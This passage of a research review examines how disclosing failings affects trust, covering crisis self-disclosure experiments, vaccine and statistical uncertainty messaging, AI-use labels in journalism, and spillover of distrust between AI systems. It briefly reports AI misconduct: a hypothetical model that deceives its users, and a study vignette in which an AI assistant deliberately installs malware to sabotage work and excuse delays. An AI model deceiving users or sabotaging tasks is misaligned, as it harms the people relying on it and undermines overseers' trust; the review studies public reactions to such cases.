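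Van Laar's master's thesis, *Organizations in control* (2015), used the same design, but its results are harder to reconcile with Fennis and Stroebe's. Van Laar asked 321 people to judge an organisation after a crisis and found that the effect of speaking first did depend on reputation. Speaking first combined with a good reputation led to better ratings of integrity, more forgiveness and more willingness to buy. Lee similarly found that self-disclosure worked better among people strongly attached to the brand.

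The studies may disagree partly because they defined a good reputation differently. The chemical company's headlines were mostly about profits and management, from which readers could learn little about its honesty. People attached to a brand, by contrast, have a personal reason to interpret its confession kindly. It is too early to conclude that respected companies gain nothing from disclosing a problem first, or that they gain the most.

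### Faulty products and moral failings

*An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type* (Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink, 2018) compared how 180 Dutch participants responded to a brand's defective product and to its misconduct. After misconduct, a brand that broke the news itself kept more of people's trust and goodwill than one that a third party exposed. After a product failure, breaking the news itself gave the brand no such advantage.

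Revealing a problem may fail to build trust because it is evidence of integrity but not of ability. A carmaker that admits its brakes fail does not become any better at building them.

*Should the shady steal thunder?* found, however, that speaking first in a product crisis worked better than being exposed. Van Laar also found that speaking first led to higher ratings of benevolence and more willingness to buy. One plausible reason is that customers who hear early about bad brakes can stop driving the car, so they may take the warning as a sign that the company cares about them.

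The finding that product crises are an exception is also less secure than the published paper suggests. *Crisis on board* (Hulzink, 2015), a thesis by one of the paper's authors, describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 186 participants. In the thesis, speaking first significantly improved only people's willingness to buy. The differences between the two kinds of crisis fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. After a performance failing, people's attitude to the brand was somewhat better when a third party had revealed the failing. If the two texts do describe one experiment, the clearer result in the published paper came from leaving out a few participants or changing the analysis.

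Experiments of this size are poorly suited to the question. Suppose that speaking first raises trust by half a standard deviation after a moral failing, roughly as much as it did for the politician Brian Wallace, and not at all after a product failing. If a researcher divides 180 people equally among the four combinations of speaker and failing, the estimated difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 0.30 standard deviations. The estimate would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, which is more than the assumed true difference of 0.5.

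Only about 39% of such experiments would detect the true difference of 0.5. Those that did would exaggerate it, because only estimates above 0.5 could reach statistical significance. A researcher would need about 500 people to detect the difference 80% of the time. Contradictory results from experiments with 180 and 273 people are therefore not very surprising.

The six combined experiments by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues are large enough for a rough check of whether the kind of failing matters. The careless doctor resembles a company with a faulty product, and the politician is closer to a moral case. Participants trusted the doctor more overall, but the effect of the different messages did not differ significantly between the two men (p = 0.41 for trustworthiness). This result does not support the idea that speaking first helps with only one kind of failing, though doctors and politicians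 also differ in many other ways.

The type of failing seems to affect which grounds for trust suffer. Van Laar's respondents rated integrity higher after a product crisis than after a moral one, while the reverse was true for ability. In *Communicating a crisis*, a study of banks and other financial institutions with 247 participants, Hoonhorst (2017) found that people based their trust more on an institution's character and values than on its competence. Whether someone had caused the crisis on purpose mattered only if it had started inside the institution. Speaking first about the crisis made the institutions seem more trustworthy.

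An AI model that deceives its users fits neither category well, because it is a defective product whose defect looks like misconduct. None of these experiments included such a product.

### Readers who suspect a motive

In Lee's experiment, self-disclosure helped only when participants were not explicitly aware that the organisation was trying to persuade them. Dolnik and colleagues had found the same in their mock trial, where confessing no longer helped once the opposing lawyer told the jurors it was a tactic.

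These results fit the credibility explanation, because people stop seeing a confession as a sign of honesty once they learn that it serves the speaker's interest. Any critic can point this out. A journalist may report, for instance, that a company published its bad news only because a newspaper was about to print it.

Even without prompting, some people are suspicious when a company reveals its own problem. Kim and Lee (2021), in *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication*, collected written opinions of this practice from 286 people in South Korea. Some distrusted it because they were cynical about all companies, and saw it as one more "hopeless, selfish and irresponsible" way for a company to handle a crisis.

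This cynicism complicates the argument that disreputable companies gain most because their honesty is surprising. A bad reputation may help if people expect the company to stay silent, because a confession will then surprise them, but it may hurt if they expect the company to manipulate them, because they can interpret the confession as more manipulation. This could matter for AI companies if much of the public already doubts their motives.

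How an organisation words its confession might reduce suspicion. Giving a reason helped in Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues' experiments, although nobody had warned their participants that confessing can be a tactic. The researchers also cite *Implications of Stealing Thunder for the Impact of Expressing Emotions* (Claeys, Leysen and Cauberghe, 2013) as evidence that an organisation can seem more credible if it expresses sadness about the consequences when it discloses a crisis.

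Bielefeld (2021), in *How to steal thunder*, tested emotional wording with 274 German participants who read or watched a company's statement about a consumer privacy crisis. Speaking first raised trust and made the company seem more sincere, and this benefit did not depend on the wording or the medium. Written statements did better than videos. Emotional wording also increased trust and perceived sincerity, but it made the crisis seem more severe.

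### What the organisation does next

Kim and Lee followed their survey with an experiment on 426 other South Koreans. They varied whether the company was the first to reveal its problem, whether it communicated openly, and whether its follow-up actions were good or poor. Revealing the problem first improved people's judgement of the company's ethics and made them more willing to speak well of it. But the effect on the company's credibility, and on what people would tell others, depended on the follow-up actions. Kim and Lee conclude that a company that reveals its problem first also has to act on it.

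This seems to conflict with *Crisis response and crisis timing strategies, two sides of the same coin*, in which an organisation that disclosed its own crisis did not need to add anything to the facts. That experiment was small, with 137 participants in four groups, and the results may be compatible anyway. It tested whether the organisation needed to say more, for example by apologising, while Kim and Lee tested whether it mattered how well the organisation dealt with the problem. Readers can assume that the organisation is dealing with the problem if they are given only the facts, but not if they are told that it responded poorly. An organisation that speaks first may therefore not need to apologise, but would still have to fix the problem.

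Fennis and Stroebe's experiments also show that a confession can help without any mention of a remedy. In the chemical spill story, the company announced an investigation, which might have been what impressed readers. The researchers therefore left all such promises out of the insurance story, and speaking first still helped the insurer with the bad reputation. But the evidence that it made the insurer seem more trustworthy was weaker than in the spill story (p = 0.05 compared with 0.001).

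In Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues' combined data, the effect of the message did not differ significantly with and without a remedy (p = 0.25), but no participant read about a wrongdoer's poor attempt at a remedy. Poor follow-up may reduce credibility more than good follow-up raises it. That would fit all these results, but no experiment here directly compared good, poor and unmentioned follow-up.

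Outside an experiment, a company that publishes a fault in its software gets any credit for honesty immediately, but people usually can't learn whether it fixed the fault until weeks or months later. Those who never check may keep giving the company credit it no longer deserves.

### Severe harm and broken laws

In the worst crises, people might be too outraged to give credit for disclosure. *Exploring the effects of accepting responsibility and stealing thunder* (2023), a conference paper, argues that accommodating responses have been ineffective in extreme crises that provoke moral outrage. It proposes self-disclosure as a possible alternative and describes an experiment to test this in a "scansis", a crisis that is also a scandal.

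We cannot tell from the failure of other responses whether speaking first would fail too. None of the organisational experiments described here compared a mild and a severe version of the same failing. Speaking first helped both AescuMed, whose drug caused headaches, and the disreputable insurer that had cost its clients a lot of money, but these experiments differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of severity.

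Fennis and Stroebe suspect that a bare confession is less likely to restore trust among people who examine the bad news closely. They therefore expect it to do more for customers than for employees, who are more involved with the company. Severe harm would presumably make everyone examine the news more closely. The one study here that concerned employees does not support their conjecture. In *Trust repair in times of crisis*, Aviankoi (2013) asked Dutch and Surinamese people to judge, as employees, an organisation that had been deliberately mismanaged. They found it more trustworthy and felt more empathy when it was the first to disclose the problem.

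Publicly confessing to breaking the law can also have legal consequences. *How to tell the crisis* (2025) describes the resulting tension between lawyers, who may prefer silence, and communication staff, who urge quick and full disclosure. In its experiment, the effect of a company disclosing its own legal violations depended on the company's history of social responsibility. The analysis suggested that the combination of who disclosed the violations and the company's history may have affected how severe the crisis seemed. This may have affected people's anger, which in turn may have affected their attitude to the company, their view of its ethics and their willingness to invest in it.

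That chain conflicts with Lee's finding that self-disclosure did not change perceived severity. A company's history might explain the difference, since a violation may seem less serious when the company has a good record. The experiment measured only people's opinions. A company could improve those opinions by confessing and still lose more in fines and lawsuits than it gained in goodwill.

### Other countries, industries and audiences

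Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared real crises in Western and non-Western cultures. In each of six pairs of cases, one organisation had disclosed its own crisis and the other had not. They analysed the messages and the public's emotions, and conclude that self-disclosure may not work in the same way, or as strongly, in every culture. Six pairs is a very small sample, and real crises also differ in many ways other than culture and timing, including the harm done and the organisation's size.

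Aviankoi tested the effect of culture in an experiment with Dutch and Surinamese respondents. The two groups differed overall in how credible they found the organisation, how they felt and how willing they were to forgive it, but this doesn't show that speaking first helped one group more than the other. Researchers have found some benefit from speaking first in the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Canada and Spain, so the effect is not confined to one country. Its size may still vary between countries, but these experiments can't be compared directly because they used different stories and questions.

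The benefit also appears in several industries. *Steal Thunder or Be Trumped Up* (2020), a doctoral dissertation with 940 participants, used invented crises at a car maker, an airline, a food and drink company and a manufacturer. Participants read the news in a tweet from either the company or the *New York Times*. Those who saw the company's tweet found the company more credible, were more satisfied with its response, and were more willing to recommend it and buy from it.

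People who thought the company's message had reached a large audience were also more satisfied with it. A disclosure that few people see may look like an attempt to hide the news while claiming to have published it. But the dissertation grouped people by how widely they believed the message had spread, and those who already liked the company might have imagined a larger audience.

The table rates the evidence on each condition for its effect on the gain from speaking first, compared with exposure by someone else.

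| Condition | Study | Direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior reputation | Fennis and Stroebe | Gain with a bad reputation, none detected with a good one | Weak: 71 and 74 students |
| Prior reputation | van Laar | Better results when combined with a good reputation | Weak: one thesis with 321 people, in conflict with the row above |
| Attachment to the brand | Lee | Larger gain among people strongly attached to it | Weak: one experiment |
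| Moral or product failing | Hegner and colleagues | Gain after a moral failing, none after a product failing | Weak: 180 people, and less clear in Hulzink's thesis |
| Moral or product failing | *Should the shady steal thunder?* | Gain after a product failing | Weak: 273 people, in conflict with the row above |
| Awareness of persuasive intent | Lee | Gain disappears | Moderate: a mock-trial experiment agrees |
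| Follow-up action | Kim and Lee | Gain in credibility depends on good follow-up | Moderate: 426 people, but one experiment |
| Legal violations | *How to tell the crisis* | Effect depends on the company's history of social responsibility | Weak: one experiment |
| Extreme harm | *Exploring the effects of accepting responsibility and stealing thunder* | Unknown | Very weak: the argument rests on the failure of other responses |
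| Culture | Zhou and Shin | Gain may differ between cultures | Very weak: six pairs of real cases |
| Industry | *Steal Thunder or Be Trumped Up* | Overall gain in an experiment covering four industries | Moderate: 940 people, but one experiment |

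## Trust in the speaker and trust in the product

When AescuMed, the invented drug company, announced its drug's side effect itself, more students ordered its free health check. The orders measured interest in the company, not willingness to take the drug. Someone could reasonably admire a company for warning about headaches and still stop taking its pills. One disclosure can therefore raise trust in the speaker and lower trust in the product, so researchers who measure only one kind of trust can reach opposite conclusions about the disclosure's effect.

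### Openness about vaccines

The clearest evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when health authorities had to decide how openly to discuss the drawbacks of vaccines. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) report preregistered experiments on representative samples totalling more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. They compared vague messages about a vaccine with open ones that described either its good or its bad features, and measured both acceptance of the vaccine and trust in the health authorities.

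Openness about a vaccine's bad features lowered acceptance of the vaccine but raised trust in the authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance, and it lowered trust in the authorities and made people more likely to endorse conspiracy theories. The researchers found both effects of openness because they asked about both vaccination and the authorities. If they had asked only about vaccination, they might have concluded that openness backfires.

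Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, an article about the experiments, adds that openness about neutral and positive features increased support for the vaccines. So people were reacting to the facts they learned, not just to the speaker's openness. The article also claims that vague messages lowered acceptance, while the paper's abstract says only that they did not raise it.

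In the article, Petersen calls the hesitancy that openness creates "reason-based". Someone who worries about a particular side effect can ask how common it is and compare it with the risk of the disease, whereas a general suspicion is harder to answer. But people can give a good reason too much weight. If, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, a vaccine harms one and keeps hundreds out of hospital, someone who refuses it because of that one case trusts it less than it deserves. So lower acceptance alone doesn't show whether trust in the vaccine became better calibrated.

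Petersen also argues that openness has a later benefit, because authorities will need the public's trust for the next vaccination or health crisis. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues tested part of this idea on 328 adults in the UK. A government representative described a vaccine's effectiveness with either certainty or uncertainty, and participants then received conflicting information about it.

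People who had heard the confident announcement lost more trust in the government, and their intention to get vaccinated fell further. Both differences were 0.34 standard deviations. If the losses follow a bell curve, the average person in the confident group had a larger loss than about 63% of people in the other group. The confident group didn't necessarily end up with less trust, because the announcement could have raised it at first. But the larger loss does show that a confident announcement is risky when contrary evidence may follow.

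Openness does not always lower trust in the message itself. The Communication Initiative describes a trial from April 2021 in which 2,928 UK adults read one of three messages about COVID-19 vaccination. One message, adapted from the National Health Service website, encouraged vaccination. The researchers compared it with balanced messages that gave risks as well as benefits, admitted uncertainties and corrected common misconceptions in advance. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, readers did not trust the balanced messages less, and those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine trusted them slightly more.

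### Doubt that the evidence does not support

A speaker can also lose trust by expressing too much doubt. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its text on vaccines and autism. The old version said there was no link between them, while the new one emphasised that nobody could rule a link out. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (*Science*, 2026) reports an experiment on the change with nearly 3,000 Americans. Some read the old version, some read the new one, and others served as a control group.

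The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports that people who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to get vaccinated. They also trusted the agency less and were more likely to accept typical forms of science denial, such as conspiracy theories. CIDRAP's *Words matter*, a news report on the study, says the effect was similar regardless of political affiliation.

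In the CDC experiment, trust in the speaker and trust in the product fell together, but this doesn't contradict Petersen and colleagues' result. Their open messages described particular features of a vaccine, whereas the CDC's new text raised doubt about a question that research had largely settled. Petersen and colleagues also compared openness with vagueness, while the CDC experiment compared doubt with a clear statement of what scientists believe.

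Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, one of the researchers, says that highlighting uncertainty where scientists broadly agree can create doubt "out of proportion to the evidence", though he and his colleagues do not object to openness about real uncertainty. A speaker who exaggerates a flaw may therefore get no credit for candour, and may leave people trusting the product less than it deserves.

### Figures and the people who produce them

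Official statistics allow a similar comparison between trust in a figure and trust in the people who calculated it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) measured the two separately in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read an estimate of UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature.

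One group read only the estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also read a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the average ratings across the three topics.

| What people read | How uncertain the figure seemed | Trust in the figure | Trust in the report's writers |
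|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and a statement of uncertainty | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the figure seem less certain but did not significantly lower trust in the figure or its authors. The statement in words lowered trust in both, and the drop was almost three times as large for the figure as for its authors.

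Across their four online experiments, with 4,249 participants, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in the source by a negligible 0.03. The statement in words lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. If trust ratings follow a normal distribution, the average person who read the statement trusted the figure less than about 71% of those who read no mention of uncertainty, and trusted the source less than about 58% of them.

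The researchers suggest that a range is precise enough to stop people from taking the admission as incompetence. Readers can also see from a range how wrong the figure might be, while with "somewhat higher or lower" they have to guess. How a chatbot words its doubts matters in a similar way, but those doubts concern one answer at a time.

One of the experiments gives less reassuring evidence about calibration. The researchers halved or doubled the width of the range around the unemployment figure, or changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". These changes had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the figure was. People trusted the figure slightly more when the uncertainty was small than when it was medium, but large uncertainty did not differ significantly from either. They noticed the uncertainty but didn't take much account of its size, perhaps because they didn't know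 what range would be normal for such a figure.

The experiments also covered a more divisive topic, migration from the European Union. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures and the civil servants less than others did, but they reacted to uncertainty in the same way.

Van der Bles and colleagues tested a real article about unemployment on the *BBC News* website, where 1,531 readers answered their questions. Some saw a rate of 3.9%, some saw "an estimated 3.9%", and others also saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the rate seem less certain, but had no significant effect on trust in the rate, the statisticians or the journalist. The word "estimated" had no significant effect on trust or on how certain the rate seemed. Readers may keep trusting an "estimated" rate simply because they don't notice the warning.

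*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a very wide range, 10% to 34%, may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. A second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, found similarly small effects for projected deaths. Saying only that there was uncertainty could reduce trust in both the number and the source.

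The average effect on trust can be close to zero because people react in opposite ways. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies by Johnson and Slovic in which members of the US public read about ranges for environmental health risks. Between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In one study, about a third thought that discussing a range made the government seem less competent.

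Giving a range did not raise average trust in the source, but being open about a vaccine's bad features did. One possible reason is that statisticians have no obvious motive to hide a margin of error, so publishing one is only weak evidence of honesty. Health officials who want people to get vaccinated do have a motive to leave out side effects. The vague messages that Petersen and colleagues tested may also have aroused suspicion that a plain unemployment figure does not.

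### Admitting the use of AI

In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied how admitting to AI use affects trust in the person who used it, across tasks ranging from communication and analysis to art. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, they ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and people consistently placed less trust in those who admitted using AI.

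Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and that different ways of framing it did not prevent the loss. They attribute the loss to legitimacy, meaning whether people consider the conduct proper. A reader may give a manager some credit for admitting that AI wrote a message, but still think the manager should have written it.

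Schilke and Reimann report that disclosing one's own AI use reduced trust less than being exposed by a third party, which matches the research on self-disclosure. People who viewed technology favourably and considered AI accurate lost less trust, but they still lost some. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say that this loss of trust might fade as AI becomes more common and reliable, but that nobody yet knows.

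News organisations face a similar problem. Trusting News, a non-profit that trains journalists, found that about 94% of respondents wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. Newsrooms collected more than 6,000 responses in July and August 2024, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Readers say they want journalists to disclose AI use*.

Ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland then put such disclosures in real stories, with a link to a survey. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports that 42% of respondents said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story, and 30% said more likely. The other 28% said neither, according to *People want journalists to say when they use AI*, a report on the study by the radio station WVXU.

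The two findings are compatible, though WVXU calls them a paradox. People may want to know when a journalist has used AI so that they can trust the story less, just as some shoppers want sugar content on food packets so that they can buy less sugar. The two surveys also had different respondents. Those in the later one chose to click on a link about AI, and 30% of them thought that news organisations should never use it. They also had to judge for themselves how the label had changed their trust, and there was no comparison group that saw the same story unlabelled.

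Trusting News ran two experiments. In one, 3,995 people read a story with or without a label disclosing AI use. Labels saying that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents lowered trust in the news organisation by a small but statistically significant amount. A label saying that AI had drafted the story also lowered trust on average, but not significantly. In the other experiment, with 2,008 people, a label about summaries had no significant effect and a label about translation had almost no effect. The second experiment named real news organisations and linked to their AI policies, so the kind of AI use may not be the only reason for the difference.

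In the larger experiment, readers had more confidence in the organisation when the label also explained how and why it used AI and how a human had checked the result. But confidence was highest when there was no label or when the label said that the organisation had used no AI. The label denying AI use was false, because the researchers had drafted all the stories with the help of generative AI.

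*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports a different effect of detail. Among its 40 participants, self-reported trust and subscriptions fell only when a disclosure was detailed, not when it was a single line. With so few people, this is weaker evidence than the larger experiment. Even a one-line disclosure made participants check sources more, though detailed ones had a stronger effect.

Trusting News also found that, on average, 44% of people noticed labels that appeared only when they moved the cursor over them, compared with more than 80% for labels in the sidebar or at the bottom of the article. The organisation suggests that a disclosure readers must click on could be a "happy medium", because it would inform them without attracting unwanted attention. But if such a label preserves trust because most readers never see it, it does little to calibrate that trust.

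Disclosing the use of AI is different from admitting a flaw. A journalist who used AI to transcribe an interview may still have produced an accurate article. *Most readers want publishers to label AI-generated articles* describes an experiment with nearly 1,500 people in which labelling stories as AI-generated lowered trust in the news organisation, although people did not judge the stories less accurate or more biased. This is the opposite of the vaccine result, in which trust in the speaker rose and acceptance of the product fell.

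These studies show that honesty doesn't guarantee more trust, because people also judge what the speaker has admitted. They can't show how much trust an AI company would lose by reporting that its model deceives users. Everyone already knows that the company works with AI, so the objection that a person should have done the work doesn't apply. A report of deception also gives users a reason to doubt the model's answers, whereas learning that a journalist used AI may not give readers a reason to doubt the article.

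### A model and its maker

No experiment appears to have measured people's trust in an AI model and their trust in the company that made it separately after they were told about a flaw in the model. Choi measured the reputation of the fictional company Hexxa, and Pareek and colleagues measured trust in an AI, but the two experiments differed in too many ways for their results to be compared.

The vaccine experiments are an imperfect guide to AI disclosures. Health authorities recommend vaccines but don't usually make them, so a side effect is little evidence of the authorities' own skill. An AI developer both describes its model and makes it, so a flaw in the model also counts against the developer's ability. The statisticians in the uncertainty experiments had also produced the estimates they described, and giving a range neither raised nor noticeably lowered trust in them. But readers may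 see a margin of error as a normal part of any estimate, while seeing an AI that deceives people as a sign that its developer did something wrong.

Trust in the maker can also affect how people use the product, because a disclosure often covers where a system works as well as where it fails. Suppose a developer announces that its model summarises contracts reliably but invents court cases. A lawyer who thinks the developer is honest has reason to believe both statements, and may use the model more for contracts and less for legal research. A record of the lawyer's total hours with the model might then show no change.

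## Whether one AI's failure lowers trust in other AIs

A lawyer who reads that one company's model invents court cases may also stop using a rival's model, even though nobody has reported a problem with it. Researchers call it spillover when one system's or company's failure lowers trust in others. When a company discloses a flaw, people may also lose trust in its rivals, including those that haven't disclosed their own flaws.

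*Spillover Effects in Age of Gen AI* (2026) describes a model by Laufer and Wang in which a crisis spreads from one organisation to others only if the news brings those others to mind. People must also see the news as evidence about something the organisations share, such as their industry. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) gives the example of a scandal about Burger King's hamburger meat lowering people's opinion of Wendy's. A scandal spreads more easily if the company, or the feature that failed, is typical of the category. On this account, news that a famous chatbot misleads its users should easily lower trust in other chatbots, because all chatbots answer questions.

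### A failed algorithm and a failed official

Longoni and colleagues ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about US government services. In one, people read an article based on a real news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state had recalculated her home care needs and cut her hours from 56 a week to 32. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for Kentucky would be to make wrong calculations too.

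The table gives the results of this study and five others with similar designs.

| What had failed, and who took part | Expected failure of another algorithm | Expected failure of another person | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, online sample | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security, representative US sample | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Fraud detection, technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
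| Unemployment benefits, online sample | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Aid to poor families, parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Consumer complaints, online sample | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.35 means the average person who read about an algorithm expected another failure more strongly than about 64% of those who read about a person. Technical knowledge did not seem to reduce the gap. The technology workers showed about the same gap as the general public, and in another study, scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms made no difference. But the gap was significant only among people who scored above 3.17 on a five-point scale of discomfort with new technology.

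The researchers attribute this to people thinking that algorithms are all much the same. Participants rated algorithms doing this kind of work as more alike than people doing it (5.60 compared with 4.46 out of 7), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected failures.

However, none of these studies had a group that read about no failure. People may have expected more mistakes from Kentucky's algorithm than from its staff before they heard about Arkansas. The researchers partly addressed this in the unemployment study by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of such calculations were wrong on average, but that doesn't show how much the news changed people's expectations.

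The study that measured trust directly has the same gap in its design. Participants read that an algorithm or a person had failed at monitoring child abuse for one police department, then rated how much they would trust a different department that used an algorithm or a person. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.02 for the person. This 1.5-point difference is very large, but in the researchers' analysis, the expectation that the second algorithm would fail too accounts for only 0.36 points of it. Much of the rest may come from a dislike of letting software judge families, which people could have felt without reading about any failure.

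### One assistant's misconduct

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) did include a comparison group. Participants read about an assistant at a company with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and many of its colleagues got into trouble for poor work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Deliberately downloading malicious software is much closer to the sabotage that alignment audits look for than a wrong benefits calculation is.

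In the first experiment, with 720 people, the assistant was either a chatbot or a human, and participants judged chatbot assistants or human assistants as a group. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants judged AIs and humans in general. The table shows participants' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how likely each group was to act immorally, for example by doing something illegal against orders.

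| Group judged | After ordinary conduct | After misconduct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

One chatbot's misconduct made people think worse of chatbot assistants in general, but one human assistant's misconduct had a similar effect on their view of human assistants. The two effects did not differ significantly (p = 0.07). People generalised from the AI but not from the human only in the second experiment. Their rating of Ezal, the AI, worsened by 2.79 points, and their rating of AIs in general worsened by about 39% as much.

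Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but the label needs qualifying. Although participants' opinion of AIs changed more than their opinion of humans, they still thought AIs in general less likely to act immorally than humans in general, even after reading about Ezal's sabotage. "All humans" is also an unusually broad category, since it includes everyone the participants have ever known. An AI company is more like a bank or an airline, and the result for human assistants suggests that people can also generalise within a profession.

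These ratings measure moral judgement, not trust. Someone might think AIs a little more likely to misbehave and go on using them.

### When trust in algorithms did not fall

In *Learning to Distrust* (2026), Roberts, Levine and Risen report 21 studies with nearly 12,000 people. Ten were online games in which players exchanged money with one partner and later decided whether to trust another. In the others, people read about everyday situations, such as asking a colleague to keep a secret. According to *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust*, an article from the McCombs School of Business at Roberts's university, being betrayed lowered people's willingness to trust a new person about twice as much as a good experience raised it.

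If the same were true of AI companies, one company's bad news would harm the others more than another company's good news could repair. But when the researchers paired people with algorithms, players' trust did not fall, even when an algorithm kept all their money. Roberts explains that people "don't lump AI agents together" because they don't see those interactions as social. Longoni and colleagues proposed almost the reverse, that people treat algorithms as one group and humans as individuals.

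An experiment by Schwerter fits Roberts's explanation. People were much more willing to trust after good social experiences than after bad ones, but the difference disappeared when the experiences were not social. Two experiments by Harrell and Traeger (2025), with 4,171 participants, complicate this explanation. Interacting with a bot made people less cooperative towards the next human they met, so experiences with machines do have some effect on how people treat later partners.

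The findings may conflict because participants were doing different things. A player who loses money to an algorithm can blame the way the researchers set up the game, and learns little about other software. A newspaper reader learns that an organisation relied on an algorithm for a real job and that it failed. Longoni and colleagues also asked people to predict errors, while the games measured whether people would risk money. But the difference between playing and reading can't fully explain the conflict. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used several algorithms for different tasks. When one performed poorly, they became less willing to use the others, even though these were unrelated.

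Most people learn of a published flaw through news of it, so the experiments in which people read about an AI's failure are the closer comparison. They give fair evidence that such news makes people expect worse behaviour from other AIs. It is much less certain whether people would also use those AIs less.

### What limits the spread

Longoni and colleagues removed the gap between algorithms and people by telling participants that states hire different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common. The rating of expected failure for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. In another study, this rating was 4.30 when the second state's algorithm only assisted an official who made the final decision, compared with 5.39 when the algorithm decided alone. A simpler explanation for that result is that people may expect fewer mistakes from any system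 that somebody checks.

The American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) advises companies not to publicise human supervision after an algorithm's error has harmed their brand, and to mention technological supervision instead. This advice is for the company that failed, while Longoni and colleagues asked about somebody else's system, so the two don't necessarily conflict. The article also reports that people forgive an algorithm's failure more readily than a human's. A company that mentions its human supervisors after its own failure may therefore give customers someone to blame, while a rival that mentions its own supervisors explains why the failure is less likely to happen there.

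These findings suggest that when people blame an algorithm, they judge the company responsible less harshly, but other users of algorithms suffer more. *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025) lists both tendencies among consumers' reactions: they blame the AI first and then lose trust in other AI systems.

An additional study by Longoni and colleagues, with 299 people, comes close to testing whether one AI's failure lowers trust in other companies' AIs. It described the same scandal, wrong calculations of unemployment benefits, as the failure of an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants' expectation that another one would fail was 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. They assumed that humans had made the brand's decisions. A developer that announces "our model deceived users" may therefore harm its rivals more than one that announces "we trained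 our model badly", although the second announcement probably harms the developer itself more.

Keeping distrust of one AI from spreading to others is only desirable if the others really are different. Longoni and colleagues note that government agencies buy or build their algorithms separately, so one failure is weak evidence about the others. That is not always true of AI. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* describes research on the combined effect of many deployed models, which found patterns of systemic failure that researchers miss when they study one model at a time. For instance, if many employers use the same hiring algorithm, an applicant it misjudges will have trouble with all of them.

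When a company discloses a flaw in its AI and explains the cause, readers can work out which other systems to doubt. If it leaves out the cause, they may doubt all of them, particularly as people often start from distrust in risky or opaque settings, according to *Advancing Theoretical Integration of Distrust* (Chen, 2025). For example, suppose people think there is a 20% chance that company B's model deceives its users. Company A then reports deception in its own model and traces it to a training method. If there is an even chance that B uses the same method, and the method always causes deception, the chance that B's model deceives its users rises to 60% (half of 100% plus half of 20%). If A explains that nobody else uses the method, the chance should stay at 20%.

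### Who pays when one company discloses

One company's AI failure can also draw other companies into a lawsuit. Longoni and colleagues describe how the retailer Best Buy used an outside company's algorithm that wrongly banned many customers from returning products. The resulting lawsuit also named other companies that had automated their refund policies.

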